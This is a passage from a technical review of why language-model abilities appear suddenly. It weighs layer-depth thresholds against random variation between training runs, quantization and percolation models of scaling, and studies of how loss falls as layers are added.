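| 4 | 25% | 1.39 | 44% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.39 | 63% | 0.69 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

On the uniform test, accuracy and loss both improve abruptly at six layers. On the mixed test, they improve at every step even though each question has a strict threshold, so a smooth benchmark curve doesn't rule out thresholds. Du and colleagues found a jump under a continuous score at fixed depth, so a jump of this kind doesn't prove that depth caused it.

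In Muşat's experiments, later items on the chain needed more layers even under a continuous measure of error, but he used small models trained on a single artificial task. Benchmarks for large language models rarely separate questions by the number of sequential steps they require.

Multi-digit addition is also unlikely to have a high depth threshold. To find out whether a column receives a carry, one looks to its right for the nearest column whose two digits don't add up to 9. If they add up to 10 or more, there is a carry; otherwise there is none. Attention can do this search in one lookup, for all columns at once, however long the numbers are. A few layers should therefore be enough in principle, and even the smallest GPT-3 model has 12. Long carries are also rare. With random digits, the adjacent column determines the carry nine times out of ten, so a model that used only that column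 would still get most digits right.

Wu and Lo found a sharp rise in arithmetic performance under a continuous score, which is harder to dismiss as an effect of scoring. But their 56 models differ in architecture, training data and size, and the curve plots performance against total compute, so it cannot isolate the effect of depth. Most other published curves have the same problem. The GPT-3 models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, but their depth and width generally grew together. Among the LaMDA models, the amount of training data varied as well, from 132 to 674 billion tokens.

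The curves for Hu and colleagues' eight pattern tasks are perhaps the most informative, because each task tests a single skill, its questions probably differ little in difficulty, and the models grew in regular steps of four layers. Under a strict depth threshold, the success rate should have stayed at the level of guessing up to a certain depth and then risen abruptly. On the five tasks with complete data, it rose gradually, though at an increasing pace. A threshold is more plausible on the three tasks with missing data, but a success rate below one in 100,000 would look the same. Width also grew with depth, and each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more data. Even a clear step could therefore have come from depth, width or training data.

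## Identical models that gain a capability in some training runs and not in others

Published scaling curves usually show one trained model per size. A jump between two sizes may mean that the larger model can do something the smaller one cannot, or that one training run happened to find a solution and the other did not. The second possibility is the main rival to the depth explanation. On this view, many abilities depend on attending to a few particular tokens in a long text. Training finds the right attention pattern at an unpredictable time, or never, and larger models tend to find it sooner.

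### Hundreds of training runs per size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same small transformers with many different seeds, using 200 per model size for an addition task and 250 for a counting task. In the addition task, models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote their answers backwards and received hints that marked each digit's place. In the counting task, models had to count from one number to another. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60.

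At many model sizes, some runs scored well on the longer problems, others scored close to zero, and few fell in between. This split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so exact match did not cause it.

The researchers varied depth and width separately, testing addition with 1 to 12 layers at a width of 512 and with widths from 64 to 768 at six layers. The share of runs that got more than 20 percent of the long sums right mostly rose gradually, but successful runs appeared suddenly between two layers and three. (An appendix lists two-layer models among those with the clearest two peaks, so the exact depth at which successful runs appear is uncertain.) Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

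Counting gives the clearest evidence for a depth threshold. Every one-layer model failed at length 60, regardless of width, though all were nearly perfect at length 30. With two layers and a width of 512, only about a quarter of the runs failed. A depth threshold would explain why neither greater width nor hundreds of seeds fixed the one-layer failure, but no theorem rules out a one-layer solution, so the cause may still be training.

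Wider models were sometimes less likely to succeed. Among four-layer models on the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as width increased. The successful runs kept improving with width, so the average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in language tasks. In one task, models turned statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent. With six layers, the result depended on the random seed. Most models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

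To imitate separate runs of a larger model, the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a released model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, using 80 different seeds. They then continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the data, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 percent all 80 scored roughly at chance or better. The model's depth was the same in all these runs. A version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded consistently at 10 percent, but it also trained for five passes over the data instead of two, so its size may not be the reason.

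### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Suppose that a successful run scores 80 percent on some test and a failed run scores zero. As models grow, the share of successful runs rises steadily. Two researchers each train one model per size:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score over many runs | First researcher's models | Second researcher's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
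| 2 | 20% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 76% | 80% | 80% |

Both researchers see the ability appear all at once, but at different sizes. With these probabilities, 72 percent of series with one run per size show the ability absent at first, then present from some size onward. If size 3 had more layers than size 2, the first researcher might conclude that the extra layers made the ability possible, even though one in five models of size 2 has it.

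The same pattern can occur when the training set grows instead of the model. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) trained transformers on a parity-based task. The share of runs that learned the task rose gradually with the number of training examples, while individual runs could improve abruptly. One run learned it suddenly, later lost accuracy, and then recovered.

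### Ten versions of each Pythia model

Baherwani and colleagues looked for this kind of variation in ordinary language models, using ten runs each of Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Most of these runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the original training with new seeds. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so either could cause a difference between runs.

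In the copying task, the prompt contains a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. Baherwani and colleagues counted the task as learned if the correct token was the model's most likely prediction at the end of training. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it. At the smaller sizes, only some models did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. In one model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then quickly rose to about 0.6.

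The three smallest models all have six layers, the 160-million-parameter model has 12, and the largest has 24. Some of the six-layer models learned to copy, so six layers are enough, and the others must have failed for another reason. Depth is easy to mistake for the cause because copying became reliable just as the number of layers doubled from six to 12.

In the indirect-object task, the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Even at around 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, most seeds often lacked this ability. In a model that acquired it, one head first split its attention between the two names, then shifted it mostly to "Mary".

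### Moving learned attention into an earlier checkpoint

To test whether attention caused these gains, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first saved checkpoint that solved a prompt with the one just before it. They copied only the attention weights, which determine how much a head draws on each token, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. They did this one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much the correct answer's probability rose, and then copied the attention weights for the top 16 heads together.

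The patched checkpoint recovered most of the difference. On the copying task, two heads were enough to do this, according to the researchers' blog post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026). One head attended to the previous token and the other found the token to copy. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already do the rest of the task but lacked the right attention pattern.

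This is good causal evidence about the last step of learning, but the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 updates apart, so everything else the model needed had probably developed by the first one. The researchers also chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the effect. In the largest models, two copying prompts shared about six of their 16 most important heads on average, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Models learned different prompts of the same task at different times, so "copying" is not a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

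### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two tasks that each have one. In the first, the model receives a row of 16 random bits and must output another row. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A one-layer model learned the output bits one at a time, each with a sudden drop in loss, and the order varied between random seeds.

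The blog post compares this to a search. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight out of 16, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. Models did worst when each output depended on about half the inputs, where the number of choices is greatest. With 32 input bits, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 updates unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. The case with all bits is weak evidence about search, however, because every output bit is then identical and a model can get all but the first one right by copying.

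In the second task, a rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours, and the model must infer the rule from earlier rows. The correct attention pattern stays simple however long the rows are, but models took longer to start improving on longer rows. With 512 cells per row, a four-layer model learned nothing in 10,000 updates. When the researchers artificially increased attention to the correct cells, the delay fell to about 100 updates at every length. The same intervention worked on the bit task.

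More attention heads helped on both tasks, possibly because each head searches separately. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) had similarly argued that extra width in simpler networks raises the chance that some neuron starts close to a useful solution. But head size also matters. At a total width of 128, a model with 128 heads of dimension one learned the bit task quickly but the cell task much more slowly, probably because such small heads cannot carry enough information about the rule.

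Extra layers had opposite effects on the two tasks. A one-layer model could learn the bit task, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 updates. One layer was not enough for a version of the cell task with 64 rules, and performance improved steadily with depth. These results average only three seeds.

### Sudden learning without luck

A long delay and a sudden gain do not require a random search. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a simplified model in which the answer depends on one token out of T. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant token gets only 1/T of the weight. As in Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues' model of induction heads, the parts depend on each other: attention and the weights that process the relevant token both learn slowly at first, then each improves the other and the loss drops quickly. The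 length of the initial delay is

delay = (T√d / 2) × ln(εT√d)

where d is the length of each token's vector and ε is the fraction by which the loss must fall before the delay counts as over. With d = 64 and ε = 0.8, doubling the context from 512 to 1,024 tokens makes the delay about 2.2 times as long. In a lookup task that needs an induction head, doubling the number of pairs in the context made it about 4.8 times as long. Repeating the relevant item within the context sped up learning by as much as a factor of four. None of this involves a change in depth, and the formula contains no element of chance.

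*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) measured this hidden progress directly in a one-layer model trained to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually, even while the loss hardly changed. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten made the model learn sooner, while reducing it prolonged the delay. Starting with fully trained attention weights and embeddings and retraining the rest removed the delay, but starting with a fully trained feedforward network did not help. The attention pattern was thus the bottleneck, but it developed gradually rather than appearing suddenly by chance.

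Some patterns form at almost the same time in every run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. They generally formed after about 1,000 updates, slightly earlier in larger models, but the layer in which they formed varied much more. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that, across six model sizes and three seeds, when a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 updates, but models always learned easy tasks before hard ones.

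Average benchmark accuracy also varied little across seeds at each model size in van der Wal and colleagues' experiments, except in two runs with 410 million parameters whose loss had spiked during training. But models with equal scores often got different questions right. Agreement between two seeds' answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The random seed can therefore determine whether a model answers a particular question correctly without much affecting its average over a large test.

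### How a depth threshold and chance can both operate

If a task has a hard depth threshold, every run with too few layers will fail, but runs with enough layers may fail too. Depth can therefore determine whether a solution exists, while the seed, data, number of heads and length of training determine whether and when a particular run learns it. Zhao and colleagues' counting models fit this pattern, since no one-layer run succeeded and most, but not all, two-layer runs did.

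Variation between runs makes thresholds harder to locate than a single curve suggests. One successful run proves that its depth is sufficient, but failed runs are weaker evidence that a depth is insufficient. If ten runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). After 200 failures, the upper limit is 1.5 percent. Rare successes do occur. When Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer models to compute the parity of a few hidden positions in inputs of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. A researcher who trained only one model would almost certainly have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

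Depth can also affect how soon a model finds a solution that a shallower model could find. Chen and colleagues report that one-layer transformers took much longer to generalise on number sequences than two-layer ones. Extra layers may also give a mechanism more places to form. The two parts of an induction head can occupy any two layers, so there is one possible pair of layers in a two-layer model, three in the three-layer models that Muşat and colleagues trained, and 66 in a 12-layer model. But having more possible pairs does not guarantee faster learning, since model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed in larger language models.

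If training stops after a fixed number of updates, a model that learns slowly looks the same as one that can never learn. Training the failed models for longer would help to tell them apart. The blog post suggests that small models may be unable to represent the necessary attention patterns, or may just be slow to find them. To test this, researchers could train a large model and then teach its attention patterns to a shallower one. If the shallower model then gained the ability, its depth had not been the obstacle.

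Neither test has been run on the large models in which researchers first reported emergent abilities. OpenAI released results for only one model of each GPT-3 size, so the jump in arithmetic at 13 billion parameters could reflect a threshold, a gradual rise in the chance that a training run succeeds, or faster learning within the same amount of training. The evidence for the chance explanation comes mostly from simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. But the chance explanation doesn't require assuming that abilities such as three-digit addition need dozens of layers, and it explains why models with the same number of layers can differ.

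## Whether many separate thresholds could add up to a smooth scaling law

Sudden gains at many different points can average out to a smooth curve. But the scaling law is a power law, so each doubling of a model's size must remove the same fraction of the loss that a larger model could still eliminate. Most ways of spreading out the gains would not produce that pattern.

### The quantization model

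Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out one spread that does. They assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of predictions that depend on the k-th quantum follows a power law:

p_k = k^−(1+a) / Z

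Here a is a positive number that sets how quickly the shares shrink, and Z is the constant that makes them add up to one.

Suppose that lacking a quantum raises the loss by a fixed amount, B, on every prediction that depends on it. A model with the first n quanta has this extra loss on all predictions that depend on later ones. Its excess loss, compared with a model that has every quantum, is therefore

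excess loss = B × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...) ≈ B/(aZ) × n^−a

The last step replaces the sum with the integral of k^−(1+a) from n to infinity, which is n^−a / a. So the excess loss is a power law in the number of quanta. If a is 0.5, each doubling of n divides the excess loss by 1.41. Every quantum still suddenly improves the predictions that depend on it, but the ten-thousandth affects so few predictions that nobody would notice a step in the average loss.

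If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss follows a scaling law, falling as N^−a. For data, suppose a model needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of the k-th quantum, so n grows as D^(1/(1+a)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the one for parameters.

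This derivation does not involve layers. It applies whenever a model learns quanta in order of frequency until it reaches a limit, whether that limit comes from parameters, data or depth.

### Evidence from artificial tasks and from Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data built to satisfy its assumptions. They created 500 tasks, each to compute the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100, and made the tasks' frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. They then trained simple networks (not transformers) with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Wider networks solved more tasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each task went from unsolved to solved around a particular width, while the average loss fell roughly as the predicted power law. Sudden steps can evidently add up to a scaling law, but differences in depth did not cause these steps, because all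 the networks had the same depth.

Ordinary text is a harder test, because nobody has a list of its quanta. The researchers examined seven Pythia models. Across the six smaller ones, the loss fell as N^−0.083, which implies quanta with frequencies proportional to k^−1.083. The largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit the curve. To look for the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens for which training would adjust the model's weights in similar ways, on the theory that such tokens rely on the same mechanism. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with their rank as k^−1.24.

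Michaud and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of that exponent at 0.2 or more, so it is consistent with the expected 1.083. This agreement is weak evidence, because the prediction depends on a, the exponent minus one, which could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44 with an uncertainty of 0.2. To halve the excess loss, a model would need about 33 million times as many quanta if a is 0.04, but only about five times as many if a is 0.44.

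The loss on individual tokens gives mixed support for the theory. On some tokens it dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest these tokens depend on several quanta, but they concede it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual. They call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest". They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to differences between training runs.

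### Later tests and a rival explanation

The predicted relation between the two exponents doesn't fit the Chinchilla data well. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a parameter exponent of 0.348, so the data exponent should be 0.348/1.348 = 0.258, but they estimated 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps. It proposes a "Domino model", in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of steps. This makes the exponents for parameters and steps equal, which is closer to published measurements.

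Michaud and colleagues treated parameters and data as two independent limits on the number of quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a formula in which both limit that number jointly, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. Repeating the same text doesn't help with rare skills missing from that text.

The order of learning also depends on more than frequency. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that a skill's priority is its frequency divided by its difficulty, given what the model has already learned. They tested this on parity tasks in which some answers built on others. The networks never learned the dependent task first when it came up 1.1 times as often as the task it built on, but they did in 73 of 96 cases when it came up five times as often,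 apparently by a direct route that bypassed the simpler task.

The same researchers confirmed that staggered jumps can look smooth. In a network that learned 64 parity tasks, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task. They also trained networks of ten widths on tasks designed to produce particular scaling exponents, and the measured exponents came within 6 percent of the predictions. The results for scaling with data were less stable and depended on which part of training the researchers fitted. The networks in the width experiment all had the same depth (five hidden layers), and none of the experiments used natural language.

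A power law may not require discrete skills. Language models need to represent many more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap (this is called superposition) and interfere with one another. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that under strong superposition, the loss is close to a power law in the model's width whatever the frequencies of the features. Under weak superposition, the loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do, much as in the quantization model. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes one part of the loss, which falls as 1/width, to this interference. If this explanation is right, a smooth scaling law is not evidence of underlying thresholds.

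### Percolation

Percolation theory, which physicists use to study how randomly connected points form clusters, is a second way to connect sudden changes with scaling. When connections are sparse, the points form many small clusters. At a critical density, the clusters begin to merge into one that spans much of the system.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, used this idea to explain a jump in a small transformer's performance. They trained it on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A valid sentence has to combine an entity with properties of its own class, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. Each training sentence links an entity to a property. Once there are enough links, chains of them connect most of the entities and properties in a class, and the model can infer combinations that weren't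 in its training data.

For E entities and K properties, the critical number of links is about √(E × K). A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties reaches this threshold with only about 402 of its 162,000 possible links. The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties should double the delay before the jump. The experiments matched this prediction for judging which properties suit an entity. For the related task of unscrambling sentences, the delay grew as K^1.5, which Lubana and colleagues could not explain.

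This transition happens as the training data grow, while the model's depth stays fixed. It also explains a jump rather than a smooth curve. Getting a power law from such jumps requires many clusters of very different sizes.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives such clusters by treating every possible input as a point and linking neighbouring points that require the same behaviour. At the critical density, if the data have at least six dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^−2.5. The size of the k-th largest cluster is then proportional to 1/k^2. If each cluster is one quantum, this is the distribution that Michaud and colleagues assumed, with a = 1. Above the critical density, a single cluster dominates, and a larger model improves by approximating one function more closely rather than by acquiring separate skills.

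Brill's theory explains why a power law of frequencies might arise, which the quantization model assumes. The theory's exponent of 1 is far above the 0.083 measured in Pythia and the 0.348 estimated from the Chinchilla data. However, Brill measures model size in effective degrees of freedom and does not say how these relate to parameters.

### What if layers unlock the skills?

None of this work tests whether depth thresholds could produce the scaling law, but the same mathematics can show what the loss would look like if they did. The calculation is only illustrative because its frequencies are assumed, not measured from real text.

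Suppose that the quanta are predictions that need k hops, and that their frequency falls as k^−(1+a). By the same sum as before, a model that can follow up to K hops misses a share of predictions proportional to K^−a. If each layer doubles the number of hops within reach, as in the k-hop construction, K is proportional to 2^L for a model with L layers. Therefore:

missed share ∝ 2^(−aL)

This is an exponential, which falls much faster than a power law. With a = 0.5, every two extra layers halve the missed share, so going from 12 to 24 layers cuts it 64-fold. The table compares this with models that gain only one hop per layer, a rate closer to what researchers have found in some trained models. Each column shows the missed share relative to its value at 12 layers.

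| Layers | Reach doubles with each layer, a = 0.5 | One more hop per layer, a = 0.5 | One more hop per layer, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 1/64 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 1/262,144 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last column falls as 1/depth, roughly as Liu and colleagues report for the depth-dependent part of language models' loss. If each layer doubles the reach, that curve requires the share of predictions that need more than K hops to fall as 1/log K. The frequency of k-hop predictions would then be about 1/(k log^2 k), which has a much heavier tail than any of the power laws above. If every prediction in this group needed more than two hops, 10 percent would need more than about 1,000 and 5 percent more than a million. A chain of more than a million hops would not fit even in a text of a million tokens, so this version is not credible.

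The slower rate, one hop per layer, is easier to believe. The missed share then falls as L^−a, which is 1/depth when a = 1. In that case, the frequency of predictions that need k hops would be proportional to 1/k^2, and about 5 percent of predictions would need more than 12 hops. That still seems high for ordinary text, but it is possible.

Tasks other than lookup chains could behave either way. Minniti and colleagues consider a hierarchy in which complex skills build on simpler ones, and relate the number of skills up to each level to how often each skill is useful. Their "depth" is a level in this hierarchy, not a number of layers. But if each layer unlocked one level, the missed share would be proportional to W^(−a), where W is the number of skills unlocked. If W doubled with every level, the share would fall exponentially with the number of layers, L. If W grew as the square of the level,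 the share would fall as L^(−2a), which is 1/L for a = 0.5.

The Chinchilla models provide a rough check. The size term in the fitted formula falls about eightfold from the model with 8 layers and 44 million parameters to the one with 47 layers and 16 billion. If each layer doubled the reach and a were 0.5, the missed share would fall about 740,000-fold. Thresholds of that kind could still account for a small part of the loss in shallow models, but that part would disappear after a few more layers. With one hop per layer and a = 1, the missed share would fall about sixfold. That is close to the eightfold fall in the size term, but the larger model's wider vectors presumably caused some of that fall.

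An experiment that varies only the number of layers could distinguish the two rates. Researchers would subtract the loss that remains in very deep models from each model's loss, then take the logarithm of the result. This logarithm should be linear in the number of layers if each layer doubles the reach, and linear in the logarithm of the number of layers if each layer adds one hop.

Both predictions assume that width and data are ample, that every missed prediction adds about the same loss, and that a model learns everything its depth allows. The last assumption is the weakest. Models with enough layers often fail to learn lookup chains, and a model with too few layers can still guess. If deeper models learned a smaller share of what their depth allows, even exponential thresholds could produce a slowly falling loss curve.

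A straight line on the second plot would not prove that thresholds exist either, since a gradual process can follow the same power law. Sorting predictions by the number of hops they need would be more informative. If thresholds exist, the loss on each group should drop at a different depth, whereas all the groups should improve together if each layer makes every prediction a little more accurate.

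## How the loss of language models falls as layers are added

Two studies from 2020 compared the value of depth and width and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that the number of layers hardly affects the loss. The other proved that extra layers are extremely valuable, but only up to a depth that depends on the model's width.

### The results of 2020

A transformer with L layers and width W has about 12 × L × W² parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. Halving the layers and making the model 1.41 times as wide therefore keeps its size the same. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared models of the same size but different shapes. They varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent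 of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only models with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios of width to depth clearly departed from the curve of loss against size that the others followed.

In the same experiments, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by only 5 percent, so a 3 percent reduction is equivalent to adding about 50 percent more parameters. The difference is still small enough to limit what depth thresholds can explain. A six-layer model of ordinary width can't do a task whose threshold lies between 7 and 48 layers. Either such tasks contribute little to the loss on ordinary text, or the six-layer model's extra width brought gains elsewhere that nearly made up for failing them. Kaplan and colleagues also remarked that depth would not matter if deep transformers behaved like ensembles of shallower ones, as other researchers had suggested for image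 networks.

In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) studied how well a transformer can relate two halves of its input to each other. They measured this by the separation rank, which is the smallest number of products that add up to the output, where each product multiplies a function of one half by a function of the other. If the halves are two numbers x and y, then xy has rank 1, while (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² has rank 3. A higher rank means that the output can depend on the two halves jointly in more complicated ways.

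Each layer multiplies together its queries, keys and values, which are all computed from the previous layer's output. The number of factors in the products can therefore triple with every layer, and the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly as 3^L, where L is the number of layers. A shallower model would need an enormous width to reach the same rank. But this growth lasts only while L is below log_3(W), because the width W limits how many such products the model can represent. Beyond that depth, the logarithm of the rank grows in proportion to W × L, so widening the model helps about as much as deepening it.

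Levine and colleagues use "depth threshold" for log_3(W), the depth at which extra layers lose their special advantage over extra width. Unlike the thresholds for lookup tasks, it does not mark the point where an ability appears. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, the threshold is only 8.6 layers, far below the model's 96.

The proof covers a simplified transformer without normalisation, without the step that turns attention scores into weights, and without the nonlinear part of the network at each position. To test the idea on ordinary transformers, the researchers trained models with between 6 and 48 layers and up to 600 million parameters. In small models, extra layers did not help and sometimes did harm, which the theory had not predicted. In larger ones, the deeper of two models of equal size had the lower loss. The width at which a model with L layers began to fall behind a deeper one fitted

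ln(W) = 5.04 + 0.0555 × L

almost perfectly (r² = 0.998). The exponential form agrees with the theory, but the rate doesn't. If the transition came at W = 3^L, each extra layer would require three times the width, whereas in the experiments it required only 5.7 percent more. The number log_3(W) is therefore a poor guide to real models. Extended to larger sizes, the fitted line gives 80 layers as the best depth for a model of GPT-3's size. It also implies that the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which has 40 layers, should have had 60.

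The two studies are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss changes little over a wide range of model shapes, and Levine and colleagues found a best depth within that range.

### Separate terms for width and depth

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of depth more directly by splitting the size term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

loss = A/W^a + B/L^b + C/D^c + irreducible loss

Here W is the width, L is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B and C are positive constants. The width term is the error that remains because a vector of limited length can't represent everything accurately. The depth term is the error that remains because the model has a limited number of steps to transform its vectors.

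They took the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed from the Chinchilla study, dropped the 40 points with the highest loss, and fitted the formula to the remaining 203. The table gives the exponents from this fit and from two checks.

| Version of the fit | Width exponent (a) | Depth exponent (b) | Data exponent (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fit | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
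| With L − 2 in place of L | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Average of 200 random resamplings | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.01 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |

A depth exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of layers halves the depth term. Liu and colleagues call this inverse depth scaling. The formula's predictions were off by 0.4 percent on average, including on data points left out of the fit.

The exponents would also explain the older formula. If depth and width grow in proportion, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the depth L, so a term that falls as 1/L falls as 1/N^(1/3). Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated an exponent of 0.348 for N, which is close to 1/3. This agreement is only a consistency check, because both estimates come from the same training runs.

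The depth exponent is the least certain of the three. With a standard error of 0.3, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.8, so doubling the layers could divide the depth term by as little as 1.5 or as much as 3.5. The exponent is hard to estimate mainly because the deeper Chinchilla models were also wider. Their depth grew roughly as the 0.67 power of their width, so an error in the depth term can largely cancel an error in the width term.

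The resampling result probably understates the uncertainty. Its spread is 15 times smaller than the standard error of the main fit, and the main estimate of 1.2 lies well outside the range of resampled values. Resampling the same data should give values centred near the main estimate. One possible reason for the mismatch is that many values of the exponent fit almost equally well, so the result depends on where the fitting program stops.

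Liu and colleagues excluded 40 points from the fit, most of which came from early in training and did not follow the same power law. They stopped at 40 because excluding more raised the standard error of the depth exponent, though the exponents stayed similar. Including the high-loss points made the fit much less certain. The formula ignores any interaction between width and depth, which they expect to matter most in small models.

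### What the layers do to the vectors

A fitted curve doesn't reveal why the loss falls. Liu and colleagues consider three ways in which a model might use its layers:

- In composition, each layer builds on the results of earlier ones, for example by working out grammar first and meaning later. Depth thresholds require this kind of use.
- In smooth refinement, the layers take small steps along a gradual path, much as a computer approximates a curve with short straight lines.
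- In averaging, many layers make rough attempts at the same correction, and their errors partly cancel.

To tell these apart, they ran about two million tokens of web text through a 24-layer Pythia model and measured how far each layer turned the vector at each position. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and each layer in between turned it by about 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6 percent of tokens. For the rest, usually the first token of a document, the vector stopped changing early.

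In deeper Pythia models, every middle layer turned the token vectors less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If layers worked by composition, deeper models should instead share their early stages with shallower ones and add new stages afterwards. Simple tokens should also need fewer layers, so their vectors should settle early. Successive layers changed the vectors in nearly unrelated directions, whereas smooth refinement should produce similar changes from one layer to the next. Qwen2.5 and OPT models showed broadly the same patterns.

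This is good evidence that most layers make changes of similar size, but weaker evidence against composition. An angle doesn't show what information a layer has added. An attention head that completes a lookup adds its result to the existing vector, and may turn the vector no further than an averaging layer would. The vector for an easy token may also keep changing because later positions use information from it.

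Liu and colleagues accept that their measurements fit a weaker form of composition, in which layers may form a few groups that work in sequence, with averaging inside each group. They illustrate this with a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model failed, then restored the correct vector at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the vector helped in two separate groups of layers. The earlier group seems to recall facts about the Space Needle, and the later one to pick out the city. If models work this way, they could need far fewer sequential steps than they have layers, and most added layers would only enlarge existing groups.

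### Why averaging would give inverse depth scaling

When L layers make independent errors of equal size, the errors partly cancel, so their total grows only as √L. Near the best solution, the loss rises with the square of the total error. These two facts are enough to predict one exponent for averaging and another for smooth refinement.

With averaging, each layer contributes 1/L of the output and an error proportional to 1/L. The total error is then proportional to 1/√L, and the loss is proportional to 1/L. With smooth refinement in a fully trained model, each step has length 1/L and deviates from the curve by an amount proportional to 1/L². The total error is then proportional to 1/L^1.5, and the loss is proportional to 1/L³. Doubling the number of layers would halve the depth term under averaging and reduce it to an eighth under smooth refinement.

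Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with small networks that had no attention. "Student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with 128 layers. When all the teacher's layers were identical, its vectors followed a smooth path, and the students' exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, the teacher's vectors did not follow a smooth path. The students' exponent stayed near 1, and their vectors changed from layer to layer in much the same way as Pythia's.

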